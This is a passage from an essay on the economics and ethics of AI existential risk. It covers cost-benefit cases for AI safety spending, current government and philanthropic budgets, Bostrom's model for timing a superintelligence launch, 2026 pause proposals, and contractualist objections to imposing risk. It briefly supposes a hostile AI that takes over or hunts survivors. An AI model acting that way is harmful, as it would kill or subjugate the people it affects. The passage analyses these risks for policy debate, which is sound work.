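2. Such a catastrophe kills at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
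3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit may arrive only at the end of the decade. Discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive. Their share is $517 billion.

The package passes even on the last figure. The inputs are also deliberately unfavourable. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

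The whole argument depends on its first step, which has little support. The reader has to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ only in the ways we are uncertain about our own, and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible for $400 billion of precautions, but it is a judgement that nobody has a way to test.

### AI on its own

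Most of the package has nothing to do with AI. Of the $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $299 billion is for defences against disease and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The package could pass the test even if the AI spending were worthless, so that spending needs its own test. Shulman and Thornley do not run one, but we can calculate the threshold from their assumptions. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion pays for itself if it cuts the risk by 0.1 × 10/646 percentage points, or about 1.5 in 100,000.

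The next table repeats this calculation with other prices. Two rows use a price for a year of healthy life instead of a whole life, as health economists often do.

| Assumptions | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Cut that justifies $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $11.8 million a life, 3% discount rate | $1.61 trillion | 0.6 in 100,000 |
| $7 million a life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 1.5 in 100,000 |
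| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1.9 in 100,000 |
| $100,000 per healthy year, 7% discount rate | $412 billion | 2.4 in 100,000 |
| $50,000 per healthy year, 7% discount rate | $206 billion | 4.9 in 100,000 |

The required cuts in risk are small. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI per century is about 1% per decade, so in the second row $10 billion has to remove only about one part in 700 of that risk. If the disaster would kill everyone instead of five people in nine, the required cut falls to about 0.9 in 100,000. At Lewis's rate, $10 billion buys a cut of 1 in 100,000, which is just enough. Greaves and MacAskill's guess is more than ten times the required cut.

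A sceptic can still say that the true effect is zero or negative. Safety research sometimes makes AI systems more capable as well as safer, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) treats this as a serious complication for any rule about how much safety research to fund. The break-even figure is for the net effect, after subtracting any harm from the added capability.

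### An economist's answer for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much to spend on AI risk alone. He started from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality rate of around 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. People can't spend more than their income, and each dollar they give up hurts more than the last, so Jones built a model that accounts for both.

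In the model, a typical American with income y chooses an amount x to spend on safety, so as to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is a person's satisfaction from consuming whatever is left after the spending, δ(x) is the chance of extinction at the end of the period, β discounts the future, and V is the value of the rest of that person's life. Spending should rise until the value of the consumption lost to the next dollar equals the value of the improved chance of survival. The model gives future generations no weight unless the user adds a term for them.

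Jones's baseline was a 1% risk after ten years. He assumed that money can remove at most half of it, and that an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. Including one future generation, the same size as the present one, raises the share to 29.5%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with risks between 0% and 2%. With no concern for future generations, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or the money did too little to reduce it.

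The large recommended shares of GDP are inconsistent with the paper's own dollar values. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each American about $134,000. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to compare the cost of one year of spending with the protection from all ten. Counting the cost of all ten years changes the result as much as dividing the risk by ten would. The recommended share is then 15.8% of GDP if the risk is 10%, 8.3% if it is 5%, and zero if it is 1%. The averages from the simulations would also fall.

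The median answer among AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5%, although their question also covered permanent disempowerment. So even after the correction, someone who believes that figure and ignores future generations could defend an enormous budget. But the result also depends on how much the spending lowers the risk, which is a guess. With a 1% risk, the baseline implies that the first $10 billion lowers the risk by only about one in a million, a tenth of what Lewis's rate implies. If the first projects are much more effective than that, a government should fund them even where the model's optimal budget is zero. The break-even figures are a better guide to spending the first few billion dollars.

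Growiec and Prettner (2025) also got a very large number in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their model, a planner facing a 1% risk would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate it. That figure reflects how much people have to lose, but no government can eliminate the risk completely, so the right budget also depends on how much the spending would reduce it.

### What governments and funders spend now

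Gilson (2026) quoted Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." This is hard to dispute for the American government. Its main office for testing advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. A loan brought its resources to about $15 million, but the think tank IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the office needs $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the funding to $100 million. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a federal commitment 500 times CAISI's yearly budget.

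Britain spends more. Its science ministry, DSIT, budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That money was part of a package of about £600 million, but the biggest share goes to biosecurity, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026).

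Private funding has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gives its totals in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the other funders.

| Source of money | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States, fiscal years) | $10 million | $10 million |
| AI Security Institute (UK, years from April) | £66 million | £60 million, before the new £120 million |
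| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| All private funders on Manifund's list | about $570 million | about $1.9 billion |

The last row adds up Manifund's rough estimates, which count some grants twice. It leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety research, which is difficult to measure. Gan assumes that a leading company devotes 5% of its computing power to safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

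Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year when they wrote their paper. Private donors alone now give $1.9 billion a year, more than the $1 billion a year that the paper's AI item would cost, so an extra dollar probably achieves less now than it would have then. Coefficient Giving also says that its main constraint is staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Even so, $1.9 billion is about 0.006% of American GDP, and CAISI's budget is one hundredth of what the AI item would provide each year.

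### Does the total view ask for too much?

Shulman and Thornley argue that a government should not use future lives to set its budget, even though they make the case for spending much stronger. Counting them supports more spending on AI safety, but it also supports almost any sacrifice by the present generation for a minuscule cut in the risk. A government that followed this reasoning could pay researchers high salaries to stay away from risky technologies, or keep colonies of people underground, cut off from everyone else and trained to rebuild civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. Voters would vote it out, and Shulman and Thornley think the voters would have a moral case for doing so.

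Ord disagreed. People can care about extinction for reasons unrelated to the number of future lives, such as a sense of belonging to a chain of ten thousand generations that nobody should break, and he saw no reason why such views should overshoot. And valuing people equally whenever they live doesn't mean that the state may demand everything from those alive now. Most people think that lives matter equally regardless of race or birthplace, but still accept limits on what anyone can be forced to give up for strangers. Ord also pointed out that his own proposal was modest. It would raise the world's spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from under a thousandth of a percent of its income, with 1% as a possible long-term target.

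Thornley replied that the objection was only to the best-known argument, which appeals to enormous numbers of happy lives. He agreed that other arguments avoid overshooting, but a finance ministry can't use them to calculate how much risk a billion dollars has to remove before the spending is worthwhile. Both seem right. A believer in the total view can consistently avoid the absurd budgets by adding limits on sacrifice, but those limits then determine the size of the budget, rather than the trillions of future lives.

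### What cost-benefit analysis leaves unfunded

The ordinary test and the total view differ most clearly on refuges, which are large, well-stocked shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Refuges would save very few of the people now alive, so they fail the ordinary test, yet on the total view they could be worth almost any price. Shulman and Thornley suggest paying for them out of what citizens would give for moral reasons. The US Justice Department once did something similar when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Shelters may be a poor investment against AI in particular, since a hostile system could search for survivors.

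Measures that cost too much would also go unfunded. Shulman and Thornley think this matters little, because the best precautions are cheap enough to be funded and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. In their example, two measures against engineered pathogens would each halve a 1% risk on their own, but the second one adopted would remove only a quarter of a percentage point. This reasoning is less convincing if the most effective way to reduce AI risk is to slow development down, which could be expensive. The method also leaves out the harm of living under an AI's control after a takeover that people survive, because the value of a statistical life is a price only for avoiding death.

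### The middle claim and the strong claim

For the American government, the middle claim follows without the total view. The government now spends very little, and the next $10 billion would have to remove only a fraction of a percent of the risk to be worthwhile. Anyone who rejects the claim has to dispute the size of the risk or what public money can achieve.

The strong claim does not follow, because a project can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. Reducing the chance that five billion people die by 1.5 in 100,000 saves about 77,000 lives in expectation, at $130,000 each. Malaria nets would save almost thirty times as many lives for the same money. Hardly any of the children saved by nets are American, so the American government can ignore this comparison, but a person who counts everyone alive today has to take it into account.

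AI safety may not be a government's first priority among catastrophic risks either. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than all the pandemic measures they propose would cost. An official who distrusts every forecast about AI can justify those measures from the historical record.

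## Launching superintelligence now or waiting

Alignment research requires little sacrifice compared with slowing AI down, and the main harm from slowing down may be lost lives. If an advanced AI could cure most diseases, each month of delay would mean deaths among people now alive. This is a reason for speed on a person-affecting view, but it counts for almost nothing on the total view, as Bostrom's 2003 remarks on extended lives implied. In 2026 he built a model of the trade-off between speed and safety.

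### Surgery or Russian roulette

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in almost every field, to heart surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease may die on the operating table, but will probably die within months without the operation. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which people who want to stop development often use. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else is on course to die eventually.

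He counts only people who exist now. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a launch immediately kills everyone, launching today raises life expectancy as long as

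(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and this is true for any x below 97%.

The 97% threshold is easy to misuse because it compares launching today with never launching, and leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower. It also treats a 1,400-year life as exactly 35 times as good as a 40-year one. If the new medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would drop to 33%. The 97% figure also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the threshold 77%, but the other nine would face the risk and gain nothing.

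A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that the same sum would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable, because the sum shows only that life expectancy goes up. He added that there may be reasons to treat a lottery that kills people at random differently from letting technology advance. Those reasons would have to come from outside the model, which only adds up years of life.

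### How long to wait

The more realistic choice is about when to launch. Safety work lowers the risk as time passes, but people go on dying of other causes. Suppose the launch happens after t years. The expected number of years left to a person now alive is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the life they can expect before the launch. The second is the chance that they live to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is greatest at

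t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where

- t* is the best number of years to wait,
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone,
- r is the speed at which safety work lowers that chance (if it falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g)),
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025,
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.

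If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the expression in brackets is 5.37 times p₀. For an initial risk of 5%, the expression is 0.27, and the optimal choice in the model is to launch at once. For 20%, it is 1.07, and the optimal wait is about eight months. For 50%, it is 2.68, and the optimal wait is a little over nine years.

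All three answers follow from the same threshold, which is that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to 18.6%. At that level, another year of safety work lowers the risk by just under two percentage points. Over the same year, 2.5% of people die, four-fifths of whom would have survived the launch, so the gain and the loss cancel out. One commenter worried that a society that ran the model again each year would never launch, because the result would always be to wait a few more years. That happens only if safety work stalls, since the recommended wait gets shorter as long as the risk keeps falling.

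Faster safety work can lengthen the wait before launch or shorten it. With a 20% initial risk, the best time to launch in the model is immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year, after 2.6 years if it falls by 50%, and after nine and a half months if it falls by 99%. Waiting isn't worthwhile at the slowest rate because the risk falls too little, and the wait is short at the fastest rate because the safety work is soon done.

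The constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At 1 in 40 a year, 200 million of the eight billion people now alive would die in the first year. The real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people's deaths are decades away, and the model brings many of them forward. With the real rate, waiting remains worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%, so someone who faces a 20% risk should wait ten or eleven years instead of eight months. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% should still launch at once.

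### If the aim is for humanity to survive

Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive needs a different formula. Let h be the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes humanity out. Then the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)), which is greatest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(h + r) / h]

Binder published a model of this type in 2021. Bostrom describes it as weighing the accumulating danger of waiting against the one-time danger of launching. The formula no longer includes the death rate of individuals. Ordinary deaths don't threaten humanity's survival, so in this model they are no reason to hurry.

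In the following table, safety work again removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and h is 0.1% a year.

| Chance that a launch today kills everyone | Wait that maximises existing people's years | Wait that maximises humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 7 months |
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |

The last column is only an illustration, because nobody knows the background hazard and safety work may not keep up the same pace for decades. If h were 1% a year, the 29-year wait would shrink to eight years. But the gap between the columns is large on most plausible inputs. With a 20% initial risk, launching after eight months gives humanity an 81% chance of survival, and launching after 29 years gives it 96%. At today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during those 29 years.

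A believer in the total view should readily accept that loss, because a gain of 15 percentage points in humanity's chance of a long future outweighs almost anything that happens to one generation. On a hard person-affecting view, the long wait is impermissible because it makes existing people worse off and its main benefit is that other people get to exist. On a soft view, the wait is permissible but never required. The wide view that Thomas sketches offers little support for requiring it, because on that view a better chance that later people will exist adds nothing to the case for waiting.

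The case for a long wait doesn't depend on totalism, though. The survival formula has no term for how many people the future holds or how happy they are. It applies to anyone who cares far more about humanity's survival than about how long the present generation lives, including someone moved only by Ord's chain of generations.

The two formulas' results differ most at the risk levels that experts give. At a 5% risk, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best choice is to launch today under one formula and to wait until the 2040s under the other.

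### What long lives do for safety research

If a successful launch brings 1,400-year lives, each percentage point of risk removed adds 14 years to each living person's life expectancy. If people have 32.5 years left, as Lewis assumes, it adds about four months. Assuming 1,400-year lives therefore makes alignment research about forty times more valuable, as well as making delay so harmful.

With a 20% risk and the real death rate, delaying the launch by a year reduces each living person's life expectancy by nearly eight years, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than about half a percentage point. Research that lowers the risk without postponing the launch avoids this loss. In Bostrom's model, with an initial risk of 20%, raising the rate of safety progress from 10% to 50% a year increases life expectancy from about 1,120 years to 1,270, even though the best launch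 date is two years later.

Even where launching at once is the best option in the model, the risk isn't necessarily small enough to ignore. Cutting a 5% risk to 4% before the launch would save 80 million lives in expectation.

The result is less dramatic for a donor comparing alignment work with malaria nets, because the children saved by nets would also live to be 1,400. But a child would no longer have many more years ahead than an adult. A billion dollars' worth of nets would save roughly 3 in 100,000 of the people now alive. To match that, a billion dollars of alignment work would need to cut the risk by at most the same amount, half the reduction needed with ordinary lifespans. This donor has more reason than before to fund research and less reason to campaign for a long moratorium.

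### Other assumptions about what makes a life good

Bostrom tried several changes to the basic model. The results below again assume that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and each row after the second adds a change to the row above it.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
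| Future years discounted at 3% a year | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also add less and less | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the benefit lies centuries ahead, while the danger of dying in a failed launch is immediate. It can even rule out a launch. Suppose safety work achieves nothing and the risk stays at 50%. At a 3% discount rate, an ordinary remaining life is worth about 18 years, and a 1,400-year life is worth only 33. A 50% chance of the longer life is therefore worth about 17 years, which is less than 18, so in the model it is best never to launch.

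A better life after the launch has the opposite effect, and it can turn impatience into a reason to launch sooner, since an impatient person doesn't want to wait for that life. But with these rates of discounting and safety progress, it is never right to launch immediately when the risk is above 34%, however good life afterwards would be. Once that life is good enough, all that matters is the chance of surviving to reach it, and when the risk is above 34%, waiting improves that chance.

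The last row accounts for the fact that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Before discounting, a 1,400-year life is then about 14 times as good as a 40-year one, instead of 35 times. This changes the results less than one might expect. In the model, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 18% if it starts at 20%, and to about 21% if it starts at 50%. However, nobody has experience of valuing a thousand-year life, so applying the curve to such lives is a large extrapolation.

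In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, the economist who estimated how much to spend on AI safety, imagines a utilitarian planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. According to Bostrom, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People who are already rich gain little from becoming richer, and they have a good life to lose. If the AI also lowers death rates, the planner should tolerate a much larger total risk, because extra years of life keep their value better than extra money does. The case for taking risks with AI therefore rests mainly on its medical benefits. Someone who expects AI to bring cheap goods but no great advance against ageing has much less reason to accept those risks.

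Many people think that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. Bostrom argues that this is a reason to launch earlier. The old and the sick may not live to see a later, safer launch, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose. He points out that people in poor countries are also less able to wait, because they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger. The argument assumes that the benefits would reach the poor and the sick quickly.

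A different idea about fairness favors waiting longer. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond that adds little. The old then have little to gain or lose from a launch, while the young could lose most of a normal life. Bostrom rejects this view, which he thinks seems plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that very old people want to go on living, but it is weak evidence that a year of life is worth as much at 850 as at 85.

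Under the basic formula, if success added only 20 good years to the average life, the best wait for a 20% initial risk would be about 11 years instead of eight months. For a 50% risk, it would be nearly 20 years. A reader who doubts that people would benefit much from a thousand years can therefore hold a person-affecting view and still favor a long delay.

### A pause just before the launch

So far, safety work has gone at the same speed throughout. Bostrom thinks it will go fastest just after someone has built a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study the real thing and use it to help them. His more detailed model has two phases. The first lasts until such a system exists. The second is a deliberate pause before its wide release, in which safety work goes through four stages:

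1. For about three and a half months, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year.
2. For the next year, it falls by 25%.
3. For five years after that, it falls by 5% or 10% a year.
4. From then on, it falls by 2% a year.

If the system already exists and the third stage runs at 5%, the best pause is about three and a half months for an initial risk of 5%, a year and four months for 20% or 50%, and a little over six years for 80%. Bostrom, who sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", also lets the decision-maker speed up the first phase. Doing so is often optimal in the model because the productive months then come sooner.

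The lengths of these pauses deserve some suspicion. The pause of three and a half months ends exactly when the first stage does, and the pause of a year and four months ends with the second, because Bostrom assumed that progress would slow at those points. He has a good argument that time is most valuable late in development, but no evidence that the valuable period lasts months rather than years. The schedule also doesn't bring the two kinds of view much closer together. With the same four stages, a 20% initial risk and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, someone who wants to maximise humanity's chance of survival should pause for about 33 years.

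Fixing a launch date in advance is probably a mistake. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The best policy is to launch soon if the tests go well and to keep working if they don't. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. They still help in all eight scenarios Bostrom tried, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by preventing a reckless one. With testing, the average risk at launch ranges from 4% to 21% across the scenarios.

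Events outside AI could also change the best launch date. If near-superintelligent systems make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, a long pause becomes riskier. If medicine cures ageing without superintelligence, people lose little by waiting. Bostrom gives the example of a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years. Most people could then wait 50 years for a launch with less risk of dying than they would face in ten years at today's death rates.

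A commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he says it could change the answer by decades. Bostrom agreed that longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but thought progress so far had been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which he saw as another reason to pause as late as possible. That possibility is also a reason to develop medical AI during the pause, since the 170,000 daily deaths do not count against a delay if they can be prevented without superintelligence.

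### What people want besides long lives

Most of Bostrom's critics accept his arithmetic but object to what he chose to count. Jan Kulveit objected that the model combines a person-affecting view with a very narrow idea of what is good for people. Existing people, Kulveit argued, also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed, but replied that concern for children favors a later launch while concern for ageing parents favors an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk.

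That last answer seems wrong. If Maria, who is alive today, wants humanity to continue after her death, then extinction would frustrate an existing person's desire. A person-affecting view can count that desire without giving any weight to people who might never be born. A view has to leave it out only if it holds that nothing except a person's own experiences can be good or bad for them, and many defenders of person-affecting views don't hold that.

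Even a fairly weak wish of this kind has a large effect on the launch date, as another commenter showed by modifying the basic model. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect to live for about 1,008 years, compared with 1,120, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of nearly 19%. If they would give up half their life expectancy, the wait would be at least 28 years in every case that the commenter tried. (The exercise also turned up a mistake in Bostrom's results. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 31 years, not 14.)

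The launch date is so sensitive because short waits make little difference in the model. With a 20% risk, waiting the recommended eight months instead of launching today adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Almost any further reason to wait will therefore outweigh the reasons for haste in the model, at least for the first few years.

Participants in the discussion disagreed about how strongly people care about humanity's future. One pointed to falling birth rates, the weak response to climate change, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. Another replied that politicians would be horrified by a world in which everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Both may be right, since people may care far less about the distant future than the total view requires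 and still care enough to give up a tenth of a thousand-year life.

The same critic argued that if earlier generations had followed Bostrom's reasoning, they would have staked everything on any slim chance of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom could fairly reply that no earlier generation had a promising chance to take. Still, his reasoning allows each generation to gamble with everything that comes after it, provided the odds are good for its own members.

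The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life, and complains that the paper he is criticizing never mentions asking for their consent. He argues that overriding their preferences on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests would be paternalism, and a bad kind when it carries a serious risk of killing everybody. Haggstrom is surely right that many people would refuse. Their refusal wouldn't show that the gamble is bad for them, since people also refuse surgery that would help them, but patients have the right to refuse even then.

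Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of preparing a defence in advance, so that if anyone objects that the conclusions are reckless, he can say he was only exploring one view. Bostrom did say something like this in the discussion. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it could be one party in a moral parliament, and that it makes sense to study the parties one at a time. The restriction to this view is easy enough to find. The abstract, as quoted in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, mentions the "person-affecting stance" in its second sentence. But the surgery comparison comes first, without that label, and people are more likely to remember it.

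### The pauses proposed in 2026

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a pause could happen. A company ahead of its rivals could use its lead to take extra precautions. He likes this option best because it needs no new authority and ends on its own when a competitor catches up, but he thinks the leading companies are only a few months apart. A government could impose a moratorium, which could last longer but might push the work into the military or abroad. Or countries could agree on a worldwide ban, but it might become permanent because development could not continue anywhere, and enforcing it might require an oppressive system of control.

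The public proposals of 2026 range from a short delay to an indefinite ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He would combine this wait with outside testing and give the government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not call for a pause of a set length. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Yudkowsky and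 Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

The next table applies Bostrom's assumptions to waits of different lengths, starting from a 20% risk. The deaths are those that would occur during each wait at today's rate. They count against waiting only if each day of waiting delays lifesaving AI by a day.

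| Length of the wait | Deaths during the wait | Risk left if it falls by 10% a year | Risk left on Bostrom's four-stage schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 10 million | 19.7% | 16.4% |
| 90 days | 15 million | 19.5% | 14.9% |
| 1.3 years | 81 million | 17.4% | 10.5% |
| 29 years | 1.8 billion | 0.9% | 5.1% |

Amodei's wait looks worthwhile on either kind of view. The fifteen million people who die in 90 days are about 0.2% of everyone now alive, while 90 days of work removes half a percentage point of risk even at the slower rate, and five points if the burst of progress is real. On a person-affecting view, it is harder to justify stopping at 90 days, since the next year is also worth waiting for on the four-stage schedule. Amodei's rule would apply each time a much stronger model was ready to help build its successor, so the total delay could be much longer than three months. The rule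 would also take effect near the end of development, when Bostrom thinks time is most valuable, although a fixed wait is cruder than one that depends on test results.

A ban with no end date is harder to justify on either formula. If safety work continues, launching eventually becomes the better choice under both, because delay means more deaths under one and continued exposure to other dangers under the other. A ban that lasted thirty years and then ended would be a disaster under one formula and a success under the other. Bostrom suspects that such a ban would not end, since those in charge might always prefer to wait a little longer. Supporters of the total view should share that worry, because a future without superintelligence might fall far short of what it could have been. But they would have to weigh it against the risk that a hurried launch would cause extinction, which is irreversible.

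## A company takes the risk without asking

In Bostrom's model, a single decision-maker picks the launch date that gives existing people the longest lives, and it makes no difference whether those people agree. Suppose a company has built a superintelligence, and its directors have good evidence that a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of giving everyone another 1,400 years. They launch without asking anybody. Compared with never launching, this raises average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,260. Many people would still say the company had done wrong, even if everyone survived, and their reasons need not involve future generations.

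### A right against grave risks

If people have a right not to be killed, they plausibly also have a right not to be exposed to a grave risk of being killed. A man wrongs his sleeping neighbour if he puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at her and pulls the trigger, even if the gun doesn't fire. He still wrongs her if he had arranged to pay her a fortune if she survived.

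But almost everything we do puts somebody at some risk, so a strict right against risk would forbid even driving to the shops. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles that forbid adding up harms and benefits across people work only in a few odd cases, and that applied to ordinary risky conduct they "would rule out all action". Anyone who believes in a right against risk needs a threshold below which risks are allowed. An American has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying in a car accident over ten years, and that figure covers the risk from every driver. The company's one decision is a hundred times as dangerous. Any threshold between the two would allow driving and forbid the launch, so people can condemn the launch without agreeing on the exact number.

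A limit on each launch would be easy to get round, though. If the limit were 1%, ten companies could each take a 1% risk and together expose everyone to a risk of nearly 10%. The limit would have to cover the whole industry, and then somebody other than the companies would have to divide it among them.

### Prospects beforehand and complaints afterwards

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, offers a more general account of what the company owes people. Under it, an act is right only if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so their complaints can't be added together. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. We should save Ann, because no single person's headache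 is as bad as her death.

Risk makes the theory harder to apply, because a person's complaint beforehand can differ from their complaint afterwards. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we give them one of the following vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
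| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a separate 0.1% chance of dying, and the rest are unharmed | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | A thousand children, whose names we know, die, and the rest are unharmed | Death | Death |

If we judge by the complaints people will have afterwards (ex post), we should choose Vaccine 1, because among a million children Vaccine 2 will almost certainly fail at least one, and that child will have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg. We should choose Vaccine 2 if we judge by each child's prospects beforehand (ex ante). Frick defends this second answer by looking at one child at a time. Suppose life in full health is worth 10 to Ann and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 and Vaccine 2 gives her 9.99 on average, so anyone who cared only about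 Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child. Even if a child dies, we can say we did what was best for that child on the evidence we had.

The company's directors could say the same to all eight billion of us. Everyone's prospects improve, so on Frick's view the launch is easier to justify than never launching. But Frick's example is about children, and adults have to choose for them. Most of the people the company puts at risk are adults it could have asked.

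Compensating victims is also a problem. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why we owe compensation to people harmed by useful but risky activities. If the act was justified to them in advance, it is hard to see what they could still be owed. Many people tolerate dangerous industries partly because victims or their families can claim damages. The company can't offer damages for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

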